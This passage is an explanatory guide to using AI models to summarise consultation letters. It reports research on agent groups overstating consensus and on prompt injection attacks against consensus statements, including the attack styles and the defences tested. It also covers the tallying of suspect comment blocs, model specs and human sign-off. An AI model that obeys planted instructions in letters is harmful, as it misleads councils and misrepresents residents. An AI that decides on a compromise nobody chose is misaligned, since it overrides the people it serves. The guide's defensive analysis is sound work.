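A user who distrusts one model might ask several to discuss the letters and agree on an outcome, or to play the residents at an imaginary town meeting. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared groups of AI agents with human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each of 100 human groups, Shao created one agent per participant and gave it that person's initial answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026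 model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, full agreement was reached by 51.1% of the human groups, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, because silent participants had made the human groups look more divided than they were. But a second comparison, based on the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

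The groups' agreement didn't mean they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

In chat mode, much of the agreement among agents came from seeing one another's messages. When they couldn't see them, 31.0% of groups ended with identical answers and 4.7% were unanimously wrong. When they could, the figures rose to 87.0% and 32.0%. A second opinion from another model is therefore more useful if it is obtained before either model sees the other's answer. This gives less protection when both models already share a mistake, and in reasoning mode 91.0% of groups agreed even without seeing any messages.

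These agents were standing in for people, which is a different task from summarizing what people wrote. They can also err in the other direction. In a small comparison with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less than the students did. So a simulated town meeting is poor evidence of how much residents would agree.

### Planted instructions

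Flooding a consultation with template letters takes some effort, but prompt injection needs only one letter. A language model receives the user's request and the letters as one long text. Developers train models to follow the request and treat the rest as material, but this training is imperfect, and a letter can contain words that look like a new request. Some attackers write instructions to drop the task. Others write a fake answer to the first task, so that it looks finished, and then add a new one. A town can't prevent this by restricting access, because a consultation exists to accept text from strangers.

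Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), measured how attacks affect consensus statements. It used opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine experiments on 62 yes-or-no policy questions, with three to six opinions per question. Seven small or inexpensive models wrote one statement from each original set of opinions and another after an attack had replaced one of them. Software classified each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis kept only the 35,521 pairs in which the original statement matched the group's majority.

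The attacks worked best where opinion was closely divided. Attacks supporting a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones into agreement. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones into disagreement.

Replacing an opinion also removes a real participant, which changes the balance in a group split two against two even when the model ignores the attack. But the removal could tip the result either way, so it is unlikely to explain why so many statements moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

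Attacks that used direct commands or claimed that agreement was impossible changed more statements than those that used emotional appeals, false authorities or invented statistics. This suggests that the models' main weakness was confusion about whose instructions to follow, and that they were less easily persuaded.

Gudiño-Rosero also compared the questions with party manifestos from 2024. In nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than those of left-wing parties that mostly support independence, such as the Scottish National Party. The thesis doesn't establish why, and the pattern may not hold outside Britain, but it means a council shouldn't count on attacks from opposite sides cancelling out.

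The thesis then added defences one at a time to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Statements whose position changed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Detector, plus structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector and structured opinions, plus a calculator | 29.6% |
| Detector and structured opinions, plus training to tally | 20.2% |

The detector, also a language model, caught more than 99% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet almost half the statements still changed. Most of those changes must therefore have had another cause. Poor counting is a likely one, because the thesis reports that untrained models do badly at the arithmetic needed to follow a majority.

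Structured opinions replace each participant's text with a label for its position and a short list of reasons, so an attacker's exact words never reach the model that writes the statement. The last row of the table adds reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for listing everyone's position and working out the majority before writing the statement. In the row above, a model without this training used a calculator for the tally.

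Even when there was no attack, about 15% of the statements produced with the full defence took a different position from the undefended model's. The test used only 40 attack texts, all in readable English. An attacker who knows which detector a town uses can keep rewriting an attack until it gets through.

### A safer way to process the letters

These results favour five working methods. None of the experiments tested all five together, and the evidence for each is partly indirect.

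| Method | Closest test | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group duplicates before the model reads them | Two copies merged under both names, on 13 older models | That it works for hundreds of letters |
| Extract positions one letter at a time | Yes-or-no judgements in new and continuing conversations, on 12 models | That extracted positions improve in the same way |
| Count outside the model | A calculator for groups of up to six, on one 2024 model | That ordinary software can tally a whole docket |
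| Treat instructions in letters as content | Deleting whole texts that a detector flagged | That it is safe to keep the rest of the letter |
| Rerun with the order changed | How much order affects answers and summaries | That comparing runs catches mistakes |

De-duplication software can give the assistant one copy of the template, the number of senders and any sentences that differ, such as the one about the ambulance route. Reworded letters will get past this step, so the assistant should group claims again after extracting them. Each claim should keep its attribution, such as "one letter says", because the notes could otherwise turn an unconfirmed report into the kind of bare statement that strongly swayed Hu and Qu's models.

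The case for reading each letter separately during extraction rests partly on tests of newer models. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both from 2026. They judged code, meals and forum comments, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements. The earlier judgements shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. In 15.3% of cases a model's most common answer changed, though chance would account for some of these. The paper's formula and its description imply opposite directions for the shift, so the size of the shift is more reliable than its direction.

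The effect was more than twice as strong on items where the model was initially unsure. Five earlier judgements had about as much influence as 50, so the clerk wouldn't gain much by splitting the file into batches. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item. The evidence is weaker for forum comments, where the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Reading each letter separately should also limit the damage from prompt injection. A model that sees one letter can misreport only that letter, provided its output goes into fixed fields such as "position" and "claims made". Injected instructions could still get through in the text of a claim, so the model that writes the summary should treat the extracted text as untrusted. In a forum debate, many comments say little more than "I agree with the editor above", so the model reading each comment also needs to see the one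 it answers.

Once every letter has a label, a spreadsheet can add them up. One successful attack then changes one label out of 1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas in the thesis a single text could reverse a whole statement. The model will still mislabel some letters. If it labels 95% of the letters on each side correctly, it will count 855 of the 900 opponents as opposed, along with 15 of the 300 supporters. The spreadsheet will then show 72.5% opposition instead of the correct 75%.

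**Instructions.** Public comments are full of commands, such as "reject this plan", and nearly all of them address the council. In the thesis, a simple program that flagged commands by their grammar did much worse than the detector. The assistant should judge whether text in a letter is meant to direct the assistant itself. If it is, the assistant should carry on with the clerk's request and report that the letter contains such text.

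The rest of the letter may still be worth reading, since a resident who plants an instruction can also be right about the ambulance route. Deleting the whole letter, as the detector did, would lose that point. The assistant also should not discount similar letters by other people. Otherwise, an opponent of the residents' association could copy its template, add an instruction and get 600 genuine letters thrown out.

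**Order.** The position of information seems to affect recent models only slightly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid an answer in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The effect can be larger in other languages. On multiple-choice questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on the position of the correct option. Models that reasoned at length before answering were almost unaffected.

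Summarizing is a different task from finding an answer, and studies of whether input order affects summaries have mixed results. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion in every possible order. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable difference. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found minimal order effects in news summaries by open-weight models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent pattern when two models summarized up to 1,000 opinions.

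The order of the letters is therefore unlikely to distort the street summary much, but the clerk can easily shuffle them and run the request again. The clerk should also repeat the request without shuffling, because a model's answers vary by chance. If a point appears in only some of the summaries, the clerk can check it against the letters.

The clerk can also test the whole process before relying on it. The clerk could take a small set of letters that someone has already read and counted by hand, then add 100 copies of one letter and a harmless planted instruction. The assistant should report both additions, and its account of the original letters should stay the same.

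## Writing the summary or the closing statement

Suppose the clerk has followed these methods. The assistant has a list of points, a table of positions and 600 letters that might not be genuine, and the council wants a one-page summary before it meets. The assistant can count every comment as filed, leave out the suspect letters without saying so, give the results with and without them, or decline to state an outcome.

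### Four policies for the suspect bloc

Counting every comment as filed gives 900 against the closure and 300 in favour. Anyone with the file can reproduce those numbers, and the assistant doesn't have to accuse anybody. Counting everything also keeps officials who favour one outcome from choosing whose comments matter. The policy fails when readers mistake the number of comments for the number of people and the bloc decides the result. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, where about 80% of the comments were fake, an accurate count of the filings was nearly useless as a guide to public opinion.

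Silently dropping the bloc makes most sense when the submissions aren't comments at all. If all 600 were casino advertisements, describing them would waste the council's time, and explaining how the assistant spotted them would help the sender avoid detection next time. Even then, it is worth adding the words "excluding 600 advertisements". In the street example, the council would read that opinion was split 300 to 300, with no sign that half the submissions were missing, perhaps including the only one that mentioned the ambulance route.

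Giving both results shows readers how much depends on the bloc. It also lets people who may know whether the letters are genuine, such as a councillor whose neighbour runs the association, see that the question matters. But it's a poor policy once somebody has proved that the letters are fake. If web server logs and phone calls show that one person sent all 600 under invented names, presenting the two counts as equals treats a known fraud as an open question and gives the sender part of what the fraud was meant to achieve. Five suspect blocs would allow 32 different counts, so when there are several, the assistant should give only the lowest and highest results.

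Declining to state an outcome is the equivalent of Wikipedia's "consensus cannot be evaluated". It suits a case where the bloc decides the result, nobody can check the bloc in time and the decision would be hard to undo. But it rewards anyone who floods a discussion to keep things as they are, and it gives an assistant an easy way to avoid a question it could have answered. Suppose the ordinary letters had favoured the closure by 500 to 100, and 100 suspect letters opposed it. Even counting every suspect letter, 71% would be in favour, so refusing to give a result would withhold a clear answer.

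### Choosing a policy

The request usually matters most, followed by whether the bloc changes the answer and how good the evidence against it is.

| Request | The bloc doesn't change the answer | It does, and the evidence is weak | It does, and the evidence is strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the points | List each point once | List each point once | List each checkable point once, and leave out the invented authors' experiences |
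| Estimate opinion among commenters | Give the count as filed and mention the bloc | Give both counts and the range between them | Give the count without the bloc, and disclose the exclusion |
| State an outcome | State it | Decline for now, and name the check that would settle it | State it without the bloc, disclose the exclusion and allow a challenge |

Strong evidence here means something like account logs, or a random sample of the people named as commenters in which most deny submitting the comments. The text alone will rarely be enough, even if a detector flags it.

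The town should also consider what a mistake would cost. Suppose it could close the street for a six-week trial, which would cost £2,000 to reverse, or rebuild it permanently, which would cost £400,000 to reverse. If there is a 50% chance that the assistant has misjudged the bloc, the expected loss from the trial is £1,000. The expected loss from the rebuild is £20,000 even if the chance of a mistake is only 5%, and that would pay for many phone calls to check the letters. The council could reasonably begin a trial before verifying the letters, but it should find out who sent them before rebuilding the street.

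### A model summary

The clerk has asked what people said, the evidence is weak, and the bloc changes the count. The assistant could write:

> The town received 1,200 comments on closing the street to cars, 900 opposed and 300 in support. Supporters mainly want a quieter street, while opponents object to a longer drive and to diverted traffic passing the primary school. One commenter wrote that the street is an ambulance route, which the ambulance service has not yet confirmed. Of the opposing comments, 600 closely resemble one another and arrived in a single night. Without them, the comments split 300 to 300. They may have come from residents using a shared template or from one person writing under many names. The file does not show which, so if the rest are genuine, opposition among genuine commenters could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. The clerk could narrow this range by telephoning a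 random sample of the 600 senders. The comments do not measure the views of residents who did not write.

The opening sentence counts comments because the file doesn't show how many people wrote them. From that count, anyone who knows the town received more can tell that some went missing before the assistant saw them.

The AI puts the arguments before the numbers and lists each argument once, however many letters it appeared in. It doesn't call any argument strong or weak, because that judgement is the council's to make.

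The ambulance claim gets its own sentence because it could change the decision and somebody can check it. The phrase "One letter reports" marks it as an unverified claim. The summary doesn't mention that the letter belongs to the suspect bloc, because mentioning this might lead readers to ignore a claim that one phone call could settle. With a claim that nobody can check, such as the near miss outside the bakery, the council would need to know that the writer might not exist.

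The count as filed comes next because readers can verify it. The following sentence gives the grounds for suspicion, the letters' resemblance and timing, and the effect of removing them. It describes what the assistant observed and avoids the words "fake" and "bot". The statement then gives the two possible explanations equal space, so a member of the association who signed the template would find nothing false in it.

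The range shows what remains unknown and the assumption behind it. The sentence about telephoning shows the council who could find out and how. The last sentence is included because the newspaper might otherwise print 75% as the town's view.

If the council also wants a headline, it should reflect both counts. A clumsy but accurate version would be "Commenters oppose the closure or are evenly split, depending on 600 unverified letters."

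### Account logs and binding results

A forum moderator can often get a single figure instead of a range. In the board-game debate, 16 participants want to delete the article, while four participants and 14 new accounts want to keep it. Suppose the logs show that 11 of the new accounts used the same device as one of the original four, and that no two of them were ever active at the same time. The assistant can recommend counting those 12 accounts as one person. That leaves seven people who want to keep the article, so 16 of 23, or 70%, want to delete it.

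The other three newcomers still affect the result, because the share would be 80% without them. If the logs contain no evidence against them, the assistant should count them and mention that they are new. The closing statement should give the number of merged accounts and the kind of evidence, but leave out addresses and device details, which a second moderator with access to the logs can check. The summary should keep the merged accounts' arguments.

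A binding close has to produce one result. Suppose the council had promised to drop the plan if more than 60% of genuine commenters opposed it. If exactly 150 of the 600 suspect letters are genuine, then 450 of the 750 genuine commenters oppose the plan, which is exactly 60%. The council therefore only needs to know whether more than 150 of the suspect letters, or a quarter of them, are genuine.

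The clerk can telephone 30 senders chosen at random. If all 30 answer and at least 13 confirm their letters, the 95% confidence interval lies above a quarter, and the council drops the plan. If no more than two confirm, the interval lies below a quarter and the plan goes ahead. With anything from three to 12, the clerk has to call more people. The council should announce these limits before the calls start, so that nobody can choose them to fit the answer. Until then, the statement could read:

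> The council promised to drop the plan if more than 60% of genuine commenters opposed it. Opposition is 75% if the 600 unverified letters are counted and 50% if they are not. The clerk will telephone a sample of the senders within two weeks. Until then, the decision to drop or approve the plan is pending, and the street stays open only for that reason.

The deadline and the last clause make flooding less rewarding. The shopkeeper gains two weeks but gets no official record that the town opposed the closure.

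### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how these two leading developers want their models to behave. Neither document guarantees a good summary. Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always live up to the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI concedes much the same about the Spec.

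Both companies have a clear rule for planted instructions. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source and gives quoted text and tool output no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old and finds this ranking fundamentally unchanged. The new version names manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

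Under the 2025 version, unquoted plain text in a user's own message counts as a possible instruction. If the clerk pastes 1,200 letters directly under the request, nothing separates them from it. The clerk should put the letters in quotation marks or attach them as a file.

OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty is a reason not to drop the bloc silently. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that when context is unclear or sensitive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than quietly decide. Similarly, the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a rule that if several approaches are reasonable and the user has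 cause to compare them, the model should briefly set out the main trade-offs, which it can do here by giving both counts.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should treat instructions in a shared document as information about the document, not as commands. It asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions, use neutral terms and show how confident it is. It also tells Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, which is a reason not to give comments proven to be fake the same weight as genuine ones.

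Beyond these general principles, neither document seems to cover the clerk's task, including how to count comments that may be fake, when to leave one out, and how to close a public discussion. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. Anthropic may add guidelines on specific issues, and gives medical advice as an example.

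It is uncertain how well that judgment works on a suspect bloc. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. In a passage about users that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that invents a compromise for the residents makes the same mistake, which Wikipedians would call a supervote.

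### Pressure, suspicion and planted fakes

Suppose the councillor who proposed the closure tells the assistant that the 600 opponents are bots and asks it to write that the opposition was mostly fake. The councillor may know something that isn't in the file, so the assistant should ask what the claim is based on. If the councillor replies that the website's logs show a single sender, the summary can include this and attribute it to the town. If the councillor replies that it's obvious, the premise is unsupported. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list how to handle such premises among the points clarified in the Spec in August 2026.

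The assistant can still give the councillor a count without the bloc, such as "300 to 300, excluding 600 similar letters". OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would end up judging morality for everyone. A user's request for a particular calculation is an easy case for following instructions. But the assistant shouldn't write that the 600 were bots, because the council would rely on a claim nobody has supported. One of the 2025 Spec's firmest commitments is that OpenAI won't allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz says these commitments haven't changed. OpenAI probably had larger schemes in mind, but persuading a council to ignore 600 residents would be a small example.

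A determined councillor can also delete letters before uploading the file, and the assistant would have no way to know. That is another reason to publish the number of comments the assistant received.

#### Suspicion on one side only

Sometimes only one side has cheated, and the summary shouldn't invent a matching fault on the other. But suspicion may fall on one side because nobody examined the other. Suppose a clerk is checking letters for and against a proposal, and 10% of the letters on each side are fake. If the clerk calls 30 opponents and no supporters, about three will deny writing their letters, and the report will list fakes only among opponents. The clerk should call supporters too.

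The assistant should run the same duplicate search on both sides, with a threshold fixed before anyone sees which side it affects. To test the assistant, the clerk can take a few letters, reverse the position each takes while keeping everything else the same, and ask it which letters look suspicious. If its answers change with the position, the assistant is reacting to the opinion. The same rule can still affect one side more, because one side may organise with templates and the other at public meetings. The summary should state the rule so that readers can judge this effect.

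#### Naming individuals

Suppose one of the 600 letters carries the name of a local nurse. If she signed the association's template, calling the letter fake accuses her falsely. If somebody else used her name, she is a victim, and putting her on a public list of fake commenters would harm her further. The public summary should describe the group, and the clerk can have a private list of reference numbers for the calls.

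OpenAI has a similar principle for personal information. KIberblick gives the Spec's example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. When the model drafts a message to her colleagues, it must not reveal this. Information that suits a private reply may not suit a document that others will read. The assistant can name an organiser who has publicly taken credit for a campaign, as the consultant in the South Coast case did, but it shouldn't name the shopkeeper on a hunch.

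#### Crude fakes planted to discredit a majority

Now suppose all 1,200 letters are genuine, so 75% of commenters oppose the closure. Someone who wants the street closed copies the association's template 50 times and sends it under names such as "Test Test". The table compares the effect of those 50 letters under different policies with the effect of 50 ordinary comments in favour of the closure.

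| What the attacker does | What the assistant does | Reported opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends 50 crude copies of the opponents' letter | Counts everything | 76% |
| The same | Drops all 650 similar letters | 50% |
| The same | Drops only the 50 with plainly false names | 75% |
| Sends 50 comments in favour of the closure | Counts everything | 72% |

If the assistant drops whole blocs, an attacker can lower the measured opposition by 25 points by planting obvious fakes among the opponents, compared with only three points by posting honest-looking comments for their own side. Giving both counts is only a limited remedy, because the council would see a range of 50% to 76% opposition and supporters of the closure would quote the lower figure.

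The best defence is to exclude a letter only for its own faults, just as a planted instruction in one copy of a template is no reason to discount the others. Calling a random sample of the 650 would expose the trick, because about 28 out of 30 people should confirm their letters if everyone answers. The town also shouldn't assume that opponents sent the crude copies just because those copies oppose the closure.

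### Who should close the discussion

The assistant can close a low-stakes discussion by itself if anyone can reopen it, as with a club's debate about where to hold its summer picnic. A person should make and sign the decision about the street, because somebody has to be able to explain the result at a public meeting and correct it if the 600 letters turn out to be genuine.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* offers a detailed but untested plan for writing a closing statement. Software drafts the statement and links each clause to the contributions that shaped it. A randomly chosen group of participants reviews the draft, the organisers revise it, and the full group then votes on whether to endorse it, with a minimum turnout required. A log records every step. Facilitators can veto a statement if they write down why, and participants can force reconsideration if enough of them object.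 The suggested threshold is 20% of active participants.

Participants can also challenge a clause that misrepresents them. In an imagined transport debate with 200 people, 12 care mainly about disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the core of their argument. When one of the 12 challenges the wording, the system offers three alternatives and the participant chooses one. A street resident could restore the ambulance route to the summary in the same way.

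The plan assumes that the organisers know who the participants are. With 200 genuine participants, an attacker who added 50 fake accounts would control 20% of the total and could send back every draft. The plan also allows people with under-represented views to make more challenges than others, so fake accounts that formed a small group would get extra chances to object.

The proposed flood detection looks for participants who submit more than three standard deviations faster than the average. This wouldn't catch a sender who used each false name once. It would also miss many larger floods. If a share q of the participants all post at one high rate and everyone else posts at one low rate, each fast account is √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the average. That exceeds three only when q is below 10%. When half the accounts belong to the flood, as might be true of the street letters, each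 flood account is only one standard deviation above the average.

For an open consultation, the town should therefore choose its reviewers from the register of residents rather than from among the commenters. It can keep the rest of the design, including the rule that people must know about any filtering, understand the criteria and be able to appeal. The log should record the size of the file, the instructions to the assistant, the rule for grouping letters, every exclusion with its reason, and each change a person made to the draft.

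The person who signs may merely be approving what the machine wrote. The plan's own estimates support this worry. They allow 30 minutes of human review for 500 participants and four hours for 5,000, or about three to four seconds per participant. Nobody can check contributions at that speed, so the reviewer must be reading mainly the draft and whatever the software has flagged. The paper warns that such systems could produce only "the appearance of consent".

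The objection is a good reason not to treat a signature as evidence that a summary is accurate, but a weaker reason to drop the signature, because the person who signed can still hear a complaint and reverse the result. The town can also make it harder for the official to approve a summary without thinking. The official could read 30 random letters and write down the main points before seeing the draft. The assistant could leave blank how the suspect bloc should be treated, so the official has to choose a policy and give a reason.

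The town can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Now and then, a colleague could add a deliberate mistake to a draft, such as a reversed count, and correct it before publication if the reviewer misses it. If a reviewer approves five flawed drafts in a row, they probably catch fewer than half of these mistakes, and the town should give them more time or find someone else.
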